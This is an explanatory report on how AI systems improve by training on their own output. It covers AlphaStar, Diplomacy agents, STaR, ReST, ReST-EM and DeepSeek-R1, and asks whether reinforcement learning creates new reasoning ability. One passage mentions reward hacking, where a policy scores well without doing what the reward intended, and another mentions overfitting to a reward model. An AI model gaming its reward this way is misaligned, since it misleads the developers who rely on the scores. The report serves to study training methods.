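StarCraft II is a video game in which two players build economies and armies in real time while seeing only part of the map. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the game's top rank, Grandmaster, in 2019, relying on two additions to plain self-play (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019, *Grandmaster Level in StarCraft II Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*).

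AlphaStar used human data as well as self-play to learn StarCraft II. A player must take thousands of actions before a game ends, and random play almost never produces a coherent strategy to learn from. AlphaStar's network therefore began by imitating human games, and imitation alone placed it above 84% of active players. During the reinforcement learning that followed, a penalty for straying too far from human play kept it exploring sensible strategies.

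The second was a league of opponents. StarCraft strategies can beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. An agent that trains only against its latest version can go round the circle indefinitely, losing the ability to beat a strategy once its opponent stops using it. AlphaStar's main agents also played against past versions and against "exploiters", agents trained specifically to find weaknesses in the others. The exploiters worked much as the adversary that beat KataGo did, but during training, when the main agents could still learn from their losses. The final AlphaStar was rated above 99.8% of ranked human players. Wang and colleagues suggest that training with a population of opponents might make Go programs more robust too, though it would take more compute.

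### Diplomacy and the advantage of zero-sum games

In Diplomacy, seven players command the armies and fleets of European powers, move simultaneously, and need one another's support to make progress. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained agents without human games on versions in which the players cannot talk. In a two-player version, their agent became superhuman. In the seven-player game, self-play led to a style incompatible with that of agents trained on human games.

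The two-player version, like Go, chess and StarCraft, is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one player gains the other loses. Such games have an equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by switching alone. An equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum average result against any opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, playing each move with probability one third breaks even on average against anyone. A program that finds an equilibrium through self-play needs no information about its future opponents to get that guarantee.

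This guarantee does not hold when players must coordinate. Suppose two drivers approach each other, and each scores 1 if both keep left or both keep right, and 0 otherwise. Both conventions are equilibria. A program that practises with copies of itself may settle on the left and score 1 every time, then score 0 among people who keep right. Further self-play won't correct this, because its data contains no information about which convention people use.

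Go has other advantages. Tseng and colleagues point out that an attacker can choose only from a limited set of legal moves, and that defending well doesn't conflict with playing well in general. But the guarantee holds only for an exact equilibrium strategy, and the cyclic attack shows that a superhuman program can be far from one.

For Diplomacy, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) repaired the mismatch in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. They first trained a policy τ to imitate human players. They then used self-play to find a policy π that maximises

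expected reward − λ · KL(π‖τ),

where the KL term measures how far π departs from human play and λ sets the penalty for departing from it. With a large λ the agent mostly imitates people, and with a small one it mostly pursues reward. Two versions of the resulting agent, Diplodocus, entered a 200-game tournament with 62 human players. Both achieved a higher average score than every other participant who played more than two games.

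## STaR and ReST: training on one's own correct answers

For mathematics problems written in ordinary language, an answer key can do the job that rules do in a game, which is to determine whether an attempt succeeded. STaR built a training loop around answer keys in 2022, and two related methods, ReST and ReST-EM, followed in 2023. Developers have since largely moved to online reinforcement learning, and the models in these experiments were weak by current standards. But the loop is simple enough that the experiments show fairly clearly what each part contributes.

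### One round of STaR

Language models solve multi-step problems more reliably if they write out their reasoning first. Examples of written reasoning were scarce in 2022, whereas many collections of questions came with bare answers. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, used a handful of the scarce examples to produce thousands more. One round goes as follows:

1. The prompt shows the model a few worked examples (ten for one of the datasets), followed by a question from the training set.
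2. The model writes a rationale, meaning a short text of reasoning, and then an answer. It makes one attempt per question and always picks the most probable next word.
3. A program keeps the rationale if the answer matches the key.
4. The original model trains on the rationales that passed, and the resulting model writes the rationales for the next round.

Step 4 returns to the original model each round because repeatedly training the latest one risks overfitting, in which a model learns the particular training examples instead of a general skill. The rounds continue until accuracy stops rising. People supply the questions, the answer key and the first few examples, and the model writes the reasoning. This is a form of expert iteration that uses a fixed filter instead of search.

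STaR is also close to reinforcement learning. Suppose the model samples a rationale r̂ and an answer ŷ for each question xᵢ, whose correct answer is yᵢ. The expected number of correct answers is

J = Σᵢ E[1(ŷ = yᵢ)],

where 1(·) equals 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The policy gradient is the change in the model's weights that raises J fastest:

∇J = Σᵢ E[1(ŷ = yᵢ) · ∇ log p(r̂, ŷ | xᵢ)].

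The factor ∇ log p is the direction in weight space that makes the sampled text more probable. Training moves the weights in that direction for correct samples and ignores wrong ones, because their reward is zero. Imitating only the correct samples therefore approximates reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 or 0. It is not an exact match because STaR takes the most probable text instead of a random sample, and trains for many steps on each batch before collecting a new one. These approximations let STaR run on ordinary training code.

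### Rationalisation

Because of the zeros in that formula, the loop stalls once the model stops solving new questions. STaR makes only one attempt per question, so it may not get the occasional lucky success that would restart the loop.

Zelikman and colleagues dealt with this through rationalisation, in which the prompt includes the correct answer and the model writes reasoning that leads to it. In one of their examples, the question is where you put your grapes just before checking out. The prompt marks "grocery cart" as correct, and the model writes that a cart is where groceries go before the checkout. If the model's answer is then correct, they add its rationale to the training set without the hint, as if the model had reached the answer unaided. In the notation above, rationalisation replaces sampling from p(r | x) with sampling from p(r | x, y), where a good rationale may be much easier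 to find.

The benefit was clearest on addition problems. The base model was GPT-J, an openly available model with 6 billion parameters, and it had to write out each sum column by column. At first it got fewer than 1% of two-digit sums right, but one round with rationalisation raised this to 32%. Rationalisation also let the model learn sums of several lengths at once, whereas without it the model made little progress on one length until it could do the next shorter one. After 16 rounds of STaR, accuracy on sums of one to five digits reached 89.5%, compared with 76.3% for a model trained on 10,000 sums without the working.

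The researchers later added longer sums to the training data. The model then solved many sums with nine or ten digits, although it had never trained on any that long. This is transfer to harder problems, but one would hope for it here because the same addition procedure works at every length.

### Results on word problems and common sense

The other two tests used questions in ordinary language. CommonsenseQA has multiple-choice questions with five options, and GSM8K has grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps of arithmetic.

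| GPT-J | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted with worked examples, no training | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| Trained on the answers alone | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without rationalisation | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with rationalisation | 72.5% | 10.7% |

The second row is the right baseline because that model trained on the same questions and answer key. STaR beat it by 12.5 points on CommonsenseQA. This brought GPT-J almost level with GPT-3, which is about 30 times larger and scored 73.0% after training on the answers alone. On GSM8K, STaR nearly doubled the baseline's score but still failed about nine problems in ten. Rationalisation contributed solutions to only 0.5% of the GSM8K training problems, probably because a hint does little for a model that can't carry out the intermediate steps.

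The CommonsenseQA result also depends more on the human examples than the table suggests. The scores of 68.8% and 72.5% come from runs that kept the worked examples in the prompt during training. In runs without them, the scores were 60.9% and 69.9%, and STaR without rationalisation beat answer-only training by less than a point.

### Where the answer key falls short

A model can learn from its own correct answers only if it can already produce some. Zelikman and colleagues found that GPT-2, an older and smaller model, could not begin to improve this way, even on addition. Some initial ability to reason has to come from outside the loop, in this case from pretraining on human text.

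The opposite problem arises when answers are easy to guess, because unsound reasoning can still end in a correct answer. GPT-J's initial score on CommonsenseQA was 36.6%. If it picked one of the five options at random whenever its reasoning failed, it would have reasoned soundly on about 21% of questions and guessed correctly on another 16%. More than two-fifths of the rationales in the first training set would then be unsound. On yes-or-no questions, guessing would be right half the time. Addition hardly has this problem, since a mistake in the working nearly always produces a wrong total.

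Some unsound rationales passed the filter for correct answers. In some, the model said that the answer must have the property the question asked about, then said that its chosen option had that property, without giving any reason. Others contained remarks on the topic that did not support the answer. On average, though, the reasoning seems to have improved. In a small comparison, twenty crowdworkers ranked rationales for 50 questions that GPT-J had answered correctly both before and after training. They were 30% more likely to rank the later rationale higher.

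An obvious alternative to rationalisation is to sample several more varied attempts per question. With GPT-J, this produced more right answers with wrong reasoning. The written working also gradually became nonsensical, and the model stopped improving.

### ReST and the learned judge

Many tasks have no answer key. A sentence has many good translations, for instance, and a program can't tell whether one is good by comparing it with a reference word for word. Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, used a reward model instead, a separate model that predicts how people would rate a translation. The loop starts from a model already trained on human translations and alternates between two steps:

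- **Grow.** The model writes many translations of each source sentence. These join the original human translations, and the reward model scores the whole collection.
- **Improve.** The model trains on the translations that score above a threshold. It then repeats this with higher thresholds, for instance 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Each time the threshold rises, fewer but better examples remain. Generating translations takes the most compute, so ReST runs several Improve steps for every Grow step. Unlike STaR, it continues training the latest model, with a lower learning rate each time to reduce overfitting as the dataset shrinks.

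On a standard set of German-to-English translations, the average reward, here out of 100, rose as follows:

| Training | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Human translations only | 70.9 |
| One Grow step, no filtering | 71.9 |
| One Grow step, four Improve steps | 77.8 |
| Two Grow steps, three Improve steps | 83.1 |

Adding the model's own translations without filtering them raised the score by one point, and selecting the best of them raised it by another six. We would expect this if the new information came from the reward model.

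Human raters scored every version of ReST above the model trained only on human translations, but they ranked the versions differently from the reward model. They rated the version with a single Grow step highest, even though further Grow steps kept raising the reward. Gulcehre and colleagues attribute the mismatch to overfitting to the reward model, whose scores become less reliable as the translations grow less like those it was trained on.

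The reward model also can't guide further improvement once translations receive the maximum possible score. This happened when the system generated 200 translations per sentence and picked the one with the highest reward. The selected translations also outscored the human reference translations. Gulcehre and colleagues suggest collecting new human ratings between Grow steps to keep the reward model accurate, which would make the process depend on human input again.

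### ReST-EM and expectation-maximisation

In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) returned to tasks with a definite right answer and tested the loop on much larger models from Google's PaLM 2 family. Their version, ReST-EM, samples many solutions per problem, keeps the correct ones and retrains the base model on them. It is named after expectation-maximisation, a general statistical method for fitting a model when part of the data is hidden, in this case which solutions succeed.

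Let y be a complete solution to problem x, let p(y | x) be the model's probability of writing it, and let O = 1 mean that the solution succeeds. The aim is to raise log p(O = 1 | x), the logarithm of the model's chance of solving the problem. Calculating this directly would mean adding up every possible solution, which is impossible in practice. But any other distribution q over solutions gives a lower bound:

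log p(O = 1 | x) ≥ E_q[log p(O = 1 | x, y)] − KL(q‖p).

The KL term measures how far q is from the model's own distribution. The method raises the bound in two alternating steps:

- **E-step.** Keep the model fixed and find the best q. With a reward r of 1 or 0, this is q(y | x) ∝ r(x, y) · p(y | x), the model's own distribution with the wrong solutions removed.
- **M-step.** Keep q fixed and train the model to match it, by maximising the average of r(x, y) · log p(y | x).

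In practice, the E-step samples solutions and discards the failures, and the M-step trains the model to imitate the rest. If the model could carry out both steps exactly, no round would lower the bound.

Suppose a model gets a problem wrong 80% of the time, and solves it by a common method 15% of the time and by a rare method 5%. The E-step removes the failures, so the common method makes up 75% of the remaining samples and the rare one 25%. A model that matched this distribution perfectly would solve the problem every time after one round, and would still use the common method three times as often as the rare one.

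Real training falls short of this ideal because it works from a limited number of samples. If the model writes four correct solutions, there is a 32% chance that all four use the common method and the rare one disappears from the training data. The mathematical guarantee also covers only the training problems, so testing is the only way to find out whether the model gets better at new ones.

### What ReST-EM achieved

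Singh and colleagues used 7,500 training problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics, and 2,342 introductory programming problems from APPS. In each round, the model wrote 32 solutions to every mathematics problem and 64 to every programming problem. The researchers checked the mathematics against an answer key and ran the programs on test cases. They kept at most ten correct solutions per problem for training, so that easy problems would not dominate.

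The largest model, PaLM 2-L, improved by 6.3 percentage points on the MATH test problems, compared with 5.9 for a smaller version. On APPS, the largest model improved by 6.4 points and a smaller one by 5.6. The largest model gained slightly more on both benchmarks, even though it started from higher scores.

Most of the gain came in the first round. To test whether the later rounds helped, the researchers gave PaLM 2-L a single round with three times as many solutions per problem. It scored 40.3% on MATH, compared with 41.9% after three ordinary rounds. Repeating the loop therefore added only 1.6 points, some of which could be noise. In another test, training on 4,000 questions gave a slightly lower score than training on 2,000, which the researchers attributed to variation between training runs that they could not afford to repeat.

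More surprisingly, the model learned more from its own solutions than from human ones. The first comparison was unfair because it used up to ten model solutions per problem but only one human solution. The researchers therefore took about 5,000 problems that the model had solved at least once, and compared training on one human solution to each with training on one model solution to each. The model's solutions still produced the better result. Singh and colleagues suggest that the model learns more easily from text that resembles what it would write itself. If they are right, self-generated solutions can be easier to learn from without being better mathematics.

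The smaller PaLM 2 model did better when it trained on solutions from PaLM 2-L than when it trained on its own, probably because the larger model had solved more of the problems. The best existing model has no stronger model to learn from, and this comparison suggests how much improvement it may be missing as a result.

Singh and colleagues also tried rationalisation but reached the opposite conclusion to Zelikman and colleagues. In their preliminary experiments, it produced many more solutions that reached the correct answer through incorrect reasoning, so they used random sampling instead. The two studies used very different models and tasks, and neither tested why the results differ. A large model has a fair chance of solving a hard problem in 32 attempts, whereas GPT-J would often fail every time. According to *AdaSTaR* (2025), several later versions of STaR also draw multiple samples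 and omit rationalisation.

The improvement carried over to related tests. Models trained on MATH did better on GSM8K, and the first round of training on APPS improved scores on HumanEval, another programming test. The models showed no major loss on 23 varied reasoning tasks, and the one trained on MATH did somewhat better when it wrote out its reasoning. Restarting from the base model in every round helped the gains transfer. A version that kept training the latest model, as ReST does, matched ReST-EM on APPS but transferred much less well to HumanEval.

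### Overfitting to a fixed set of problems

On APPS, the second round lowered the model's scores on the test problems and on HumanEval, even though its success rate on the training problems kept climbing. On MATH, the test score kept rising, but by much less than the training score.

Singh and colleagues suspect that the model was overfitting to a small set of problems, and the sizes of the two collections fit this explanation. APPS had 2,342 problems, and extra rounds produced new solutions to them without adding problems. With a limit of ten solutions per problem, APPS could provide at most 23,420 training examples. MATH had about three times as many problems and did not show the decline.

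On GSM8K, the final STaR model without rationalisation trained on its own correct solutions to 25% of the training problems but solved only 10.1% of the test problems. Over more than 30 rounds of practice, it had probably learned something specific to the training problems. The gap was much smaller on CommonsenseQA, with 69.7% of the training problems against 68.8% of the held-out problems.

In a fixed problem set, fewer problems also remain useful for training after each round. When Singh and colleagues grouped the MATH problems by how often the base model solved them, the model improved most on those solved between 25% and 75% of the time and less on those solved under 25% of the time. AlphaGo Zero avoided this shortage through self-play, but ReST-EM needs people to write a collection of problems for each new kind of task.

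### Attempts to delay the plateau

STaR and ReST-EM throw away every wrong solution, even though most of the model's solutions to hard problems are wrong. *V-STaR* (Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) used them to train a second model as a verifier. The verifier learns from pairs of solutions to the same problem, one right and one wrong, to score the right one higher. At test time the solver writes 64 solutions and the verifier picks one.

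In three rounds with Llama 2 models, V-STaR scored 6 to 17 points higher in mathematics than earlier self-improvement and verification methods, and 4 to 12 points higher in programming. Part of its lead over plain STaR comes from making multiple attempts at each test problem, while STaR made only one. The verifier also improved more from round to round than the solver did. A fourth round on a set of basic programming problems added only 0.3 points. V-STaR therefore reached a higher plateau, but it still leveled off after about three rounds.

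Hosseini and colleagues also tried using the verifier to choose which correct solutions the solver should train on, but found no substantial gain on the one task they tested.

Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *B-STaR*, studied why such loops level off, usually after three to five rounds in earlier work. They ran nine rounds on MATH with Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and tracked how varied its correct solutions were. Variety fell sharply when the answer key was the only filter. Compared with a model trained only on human solutions, the self-trained model solved more problems in one attempt (pass@1 of 23.0% against 17.0%) but slightly fewer in 32 attempts (pass@32 of 57.2% against 60.8%). It had become more reliable on the problems it could solve, but a narrower range of problems could supply training data for later rounds.

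Singh and colleagues, however, had found that after ReST-EM, PaLM 2-L solved more problems than the base model at every number of attempts they tried, though its lead was typically largest with a single attempt. They used a much larger model and fewer rounds, so the results don't necessarily conflict.

B-STaR tries to preserve variety by adjusting two settings in every round. One is the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is. The other is the score that a solution needs from a reward model, which B-STaR uses alongside the answer key. For each problem it calculates

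balance score = min(n′/n*, 1) · n′/n,

where n is the number of solutions that pass the filter, n′ is the number of those that are correct and distinct, and n* is the number of correct solutions wanted. If ten solutions pass, six of them are correct and distinct, and the target is eight, the score is 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45. The first factor rewards having enough good solutions, and the second penalises bad ones that slip through. Before each round, B-STaR tries different settings on 600 problems and chooses those with the highest average score. In the main run, the temperature began at 0.5 and had reached 1.1 by the fifth round.

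| Mistral-7B on MATH | Pass@1 | Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|
| Human solutions only | 17.0% | 60.8% |
| ReST-EM, answer key only | 22.8% | 60.0% |
| ReST-EM with reward model | 24.2% | 62.8% |
| B-STaR | 27.8% | 67.2% |

The method in the third row is the fairest comparison, since it also uses a reward model. B-STaR beats it on both measures, and B-STaR's accuracy kept rising after the other methods had stalled. But B-STaR also seemed to be approaching a limit. Its average balance score rose from 0.470 in the first round to 0.673 in the seventh, then only to 0.678 and 0.679. On a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B, its lead over ReST-EM on MATH was just one point, 29.2% against 28.2%.

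Shorter rounds also keep the data fresh. As Zeng and colleagues point out, a loop that trains briefly, samples again and continues from the latest model becomes online reinforcement learning. *ReST-RL* (2025) filters solutions as ReST does, then has the model write new endings to selected partial solutions and learn from them by online reinforcement learning.

### A retest in 2026

In May 2026, Zhong, Ding and colleagues, in *Better, Faster*, ran STaR and ReST-EM on newer models that write much longer reasoning. The main tests were GSM8K and MedQA, which has multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each model first trained on about 1,000 examples of reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, then practised on the remaining questions using only the answer key.

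On MedQA, the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, started at 38.1% accuracy. Over five rounds, accuracy with both STaR and ReST-EM rose at first and then fell. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the models overfitted to easy questions, which supplied most of the correct solutions. Even their strongest model, with 7 billion parameters, failed all ten attempts on more than 500 of the roughly 8,300 practice questions.

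Their own method, HSIR, recovers some of these failures. It looks for places where a failed solution had reached the correct answer before going astray, cuts the text there and has the model answer at once. It also discards repetitive solutions. The scores for the first three rounds on MedQA were:

| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | 36.0% | 37.8% | 38.5% |
| ReST-EM | 41.6% | 42.8% | 45.5% |
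| HSIR | 45.3% | 46.5% | 46.6% |

HSIR did not decline over five rounds, but its gains shrank, which Zhong and colleagues take as a sign that this kind of self-improvement has an upper limit.

The study also compared self-training with distillation, which here meant training on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, using the full set of questions. On GSM8K, three rounds of ReST-EM beat distillation at all three model sizes. On MedQA, distillation did better at all three sizes, and the gap was large for the 7-billion-parameter model (74.0% against 65.3%). Medical questions depend heavily on factual knowledge, and a model that never learned the facts may not be able to supply them through practice.

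DeepSeek-R1 contributed to the self-training runs too, through the first 1,000 examples. In a further test on MedQA, Zhong and colleagues changed the source of these examples for Qwen2.5-3B and ran one round of each method:

| Source of the first examples | Before the loop | After STaR | After ReST-EM |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.0% | 49.3% | 55.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B itself | 48.7% | 47.5% | 49.8% |
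| Qwen2.5-1.5B, a weaker model | 42.5% | 43.4% | 47.2% |

ReST-EM gained 6.2 points with examples from DeepSeek-R1. When the model wrote its own examples, guided by three samples from DeepSeek-R1, it started from almost the same score but gained only 1.1 points. With examples from the weaker model, it gained 4.7 points from a much lower starting score, so better examples don't always lead to larger gains. These results come from a single round on one task, but they suggest that some of the improvement credited to a model's own practice can depend on earlier help from a stronger model.

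## DeepSeek-R1-Zero and reinforcement learning on checkable answers

STaR and ReST-EM work in separate rounds, while online reinforcement learning makes the rounds so short that they merge. The model answers a few hundred questions, its weights change slightly, and the changed model answers the next few hundred. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards when an automatic check supplies the reward. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the method as integrating data generation and training in a single loop.

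DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, made this approach famous in January 2025 with two models, DeepSeek-R1-Zero and DeepSeek-R1. An outside researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* calls R1 "quite influential" among AI researchers. R1-Zero learned to reason at length without first imitating any worked solutions, which makes it the purer experiment. R1 is the more direct precedent for the forecast because it trained on text that R1-Zero and an intermediate model had written.

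### How R1-Zero trained

R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's technical paper, lists 26,000 training questions in mathematics, 17,000 in programming, 22,000 in science and 15,000 in logic. The mathematics questions came from exams and competitions, and some of the logic puzzles were synthetic. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it had no reliable way to check them. These add up to 80,000 questions, but the paper also describes 10,400 training steps of 32 questions each as 1.6 passes through the data, which would require a set of about 208,000.

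Each step has four parts:

1. The model writes 16 answers to each question. The prompt asks for reasoning followed by an answer and gives no advice on how to reason.
2. A program compares each final answer with the key, or runs the code on test cases. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, with a further reward for putting the reasoning and the answer in the right format.
3. The program compares each reward with the others for the same question.
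4. Training makes the better answers more probable and the worse ones less probable, with a limit on how far one batch can shift the model.

The third part gives the method its name, Group Relative Policy Optimization. If r is an answer's reward, its score is

A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Suppose one answer in 16 is correct, and leave the format reward aside. The mean is 0.0625 and the standard deviation 0.242, so the correct answer scores 0.9375 / 0.242 = 3.87 and each wrong one scores −0.26. Other groups work out as follows:

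| Correct answers out of 16 | Score of each correct answer | Score of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | – |

A rare success thus gets a much stronger push than a routine one, whereas plain imitation of correct answers treats them alike.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero generated 8,192 answers at a time, trained on them for 16 steps, and then generated a new batch. Over the whole run, it generated 650 batches, or about 5.3 million answers. ReST-EM went through at most three rounds of generating answers and training on them.

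DeepSeek did not use a learned reward model for these tasks because it had found that such models are prone to reward hacking, in which a policy scores well without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

### What R1-Zero gained

In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) report that DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a competition for American high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. On the hardest level of the MATH problems, accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%.

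The model's answers also grew much longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common. Some of the improvement depended on a higher length limit. When DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, accuracy and answer length both jumped. The run ended 2,200 steps later, so it doesn't clearly show when this kind of training would have stopped helping.

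R1-Zero may have picked up some reasoning habits from other models, because its base model was trained on web pages containing many answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek therefore repeated the training on Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released before OpenAI's first reasoning model. The resulting model scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME and 18.1% on the 2025 exam, compared with 7.9% and 4.6% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version. The training evidently doesn't need reasoning text from other models, though it may need a capable base model. In DeepSeek's early experiments, models with 7 and 16 billion parameters made no meaningful progress on AIME and tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer.

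DeepSeek also tried to copy AlphaZero more closely by using tree search to find answers and then training the model on them. Search improved the answers, but repeating the cycle did not keep improving the model. Text can continue in far more ways than a chess game, and DeepSeek could not train a network to judge unfinished reasoning well enough to guide the search. The cruder method that worked was to have the model attempt each problem 16 times and check the final answers.

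### Training the next model on filtered reasoning

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To build a more usable successor, DeepSeek turned its outputs into training data in several stages:

1. R1-Zero answered thousands of questions, and a filter kept the correct and readable solutions. Human annotators rewrote some in a conversational style, another DeepSeek model rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results. The base model trained on these to become Dev1.
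2. Reinforcement learning turned Dev1 into Dev2.
3. The model from stage 2 wrote several solutions to each of a large set of questions. DeepSeek kept about 600,000 correct ones, discarding those with mixed languages or long paragraphs. It added about 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions, translation and other tasks. The original base model trained on all 800,000 to become Dev3.
4. More reinforcement learning turned Dev3 into R1.

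| Model | AIME 2024 | Codeforces rating (programming contests) | AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 1,444 | 24.7% |
| Dev1 | 59.0% | 1,534 | 50.1% |
| Dev2 | 74.0% | 1,687 | 55.8% |
| Dev3 | 78.1% | 1,746 | 62.1% |
| R1 | 79.8% | 2,029 | 87.6% |

The comparison between Dev2 and Dev3 is the most relevant to the forecast. Dev3 started again from the base model and had no reinforcement learning of its own, yet it slightly outperformed Dev2, which had written its reasoning data. Training on filtered text was therefore enough to transfer the reasoning skill. By DeepSeek's accounting, creating the training data took only 5,000 of the project's 147,000 GPU-hours.

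The table is weaker evidence that each generation surpasses the last. R1 was far better than R1-Zero at programming and general requests but barely better on AIME. It did worse on a Chinese mathematics olympiad (78.8% against 88.1%) and on graduate-level science questions (71.5% against 75.8%). Every model in the table was also trained from the same base model. DeepSeek did not use the 800,000 examples to pretrain a stronger base and repeat the cycle.

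People wrote most of the text used to train the base model and many of the questions and reference answers. Annotators set the style of the first examples and checked the model-written ones. For about 7,700 programming problems without public test cases, an older DeepSeek model wrote candidate tests, and DeepSeek kept those that correct submissions passed and faulty ones failed. So models helped build the verifier too, though it still depended on existing solutions. People did not have to write most of the 600,000 chains of reasoning.

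DeepSeek also trained six smaller models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on the 800,000 examples. At 32 billion parameters it compared this distillation with reinforcement learning on the same kind of base model:

| Qwen2.5-32B after | AIME 2024 | Graduate-level science | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| Training on the 800,000 examples | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |

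A model with a stronger teacher is better off copying it than practising alone, but a developer's best model does not have that option.

### New ability or greater reliability?

Training could raise AIME accuracy fivefold by letting the model solve problems that were beyond it, or by making it reliably solve problems it used to solve only occasionally. If only the second happens, the base model limits what the training loop can achieve.

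Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared open models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual problems. They used pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. With one attempt, the trained models solved more problems than the base models. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then overtook them. On one set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its trained version at 128 attempts.

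The gap grew as training went on. Yue and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 olympiad-style problems and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@1, test problems | Pass@256, test problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

After step 150, accuracy rose by another 16 points on the training problems but by only 3 on new problems. This looks like the overfitting that ReST-EM showed on its small set of programming problems, and a larger set of questions might have reduced the loss of coverage.

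Two closer checks support the main finding. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, the base model solved 23 at least once, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the base model's successes. When the researchers read its reasoning on the hardest problems it had solved, they found at least one sound solution in five of the six clear cases.

Part of the cause is entropy collapse, in which a policy loses variety during training and keeps giving nearly the same answers. But when Yue and colleagues made the trained model's sampling more random to compensate, it still solved fewer problems than the base model. They suggest a deeper cause, which did not apply to Go. AlphaGo Zero could start from random play because a Go position has a few hundred legal moves. A language model needs pretraining to get its first rewards, but pretraining also confines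 its exploration, because answers far from what it already tends to write are mostly nonsense and earn no reward. Distillation did not have this limit. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs beat its base model at every number of attempts.

The best-known reply is *ProRL*, by Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), who argued that such experiments stop too early. ProRL trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a mix of reasoning tasks for about 2,000 steps, using 16,000 GPU-hours, according to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025). The method controlled the loss of variety and periodically reset the policy. *ProRL* reported solution strategies beyond the base model's abilities, and scores that rivalled those of larger models on some benchmarks. Yue and colleagues had left open whether a model trained for longer would eventually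 overtake the base model.

Greater reliability on each step also sharply raises the share of long tasks a model can finish. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time finishes about 1% of such tasks, and one that gets each step right 98% of the time finishes 67%. The first model could already do every step, but only the second finishes tasks often enough to provide a steady supply to learn from.

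### The 2026 tests

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gives a criterion for settling the dispute. If the trained model solves problems that the base model could not solve within the same large number of attempts, training has expanded the range of problems the model can solve. If only pass@1 rises, training has redistributed probability among solutions the model already had. To get past problems that never earn a reward, the paper proposes a curriculum that controls the order of the training problems.

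In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (October 2026), Cheng, Huang and colleagues found evidence for both sides, with training narrowing a model's ability in some cases and widening it in others. They trained Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B on 48,000 mathematics problems and allowed up to 1,024 attempts at each test problem. Most often, especially in mathematics, pass@1 rose and pass@1024 fell, which matched Yue's result. On a puzzle called BoxNet, which the base model rarely solved, the trained Qwen model improved on both measures, from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34.0% to 51.0% with 1,024. Adding 5,000 programming problems to the training set reversed the direction of the change in coverage on one programming benchmark.

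The researchers also compared how the Qwen model solved 240 questions before and after training, using 16 answers per question each time. The average number of distinct approaches per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers used an approach that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to that question. For one programming problem, all 16 of the base model's answers compared pairs of positions directly, while 11 of the trained model's answers used a faster binary search.

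This is suggestive, but 16 samples are too few to show that an approach is new. An approach the base model uses 5% of the time would be missing from 44% of such sets of 16. Even the BoxNet result may only show that training made rare successes more common. If training raises the chance of solving a problem from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 1,024 attempts rises from about 10% to nearly 100%, although the model could already solve the problem before training. Cheng and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model of training, shifting probability among existing strategies can widen or narrow coverage without creating new ones.

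Wen and colleagues (2026), cited by Cheng and colleagues, found that grading the reasoning as well as the final answer can change which model appears to have the broader coverage. The evidence now supports the conclusion that reinforcement learning can make very rare successes common, sometimes on tasks the model was not trained on. But nobody has clearly shown it producing strategies that the base model had no chance of finding.

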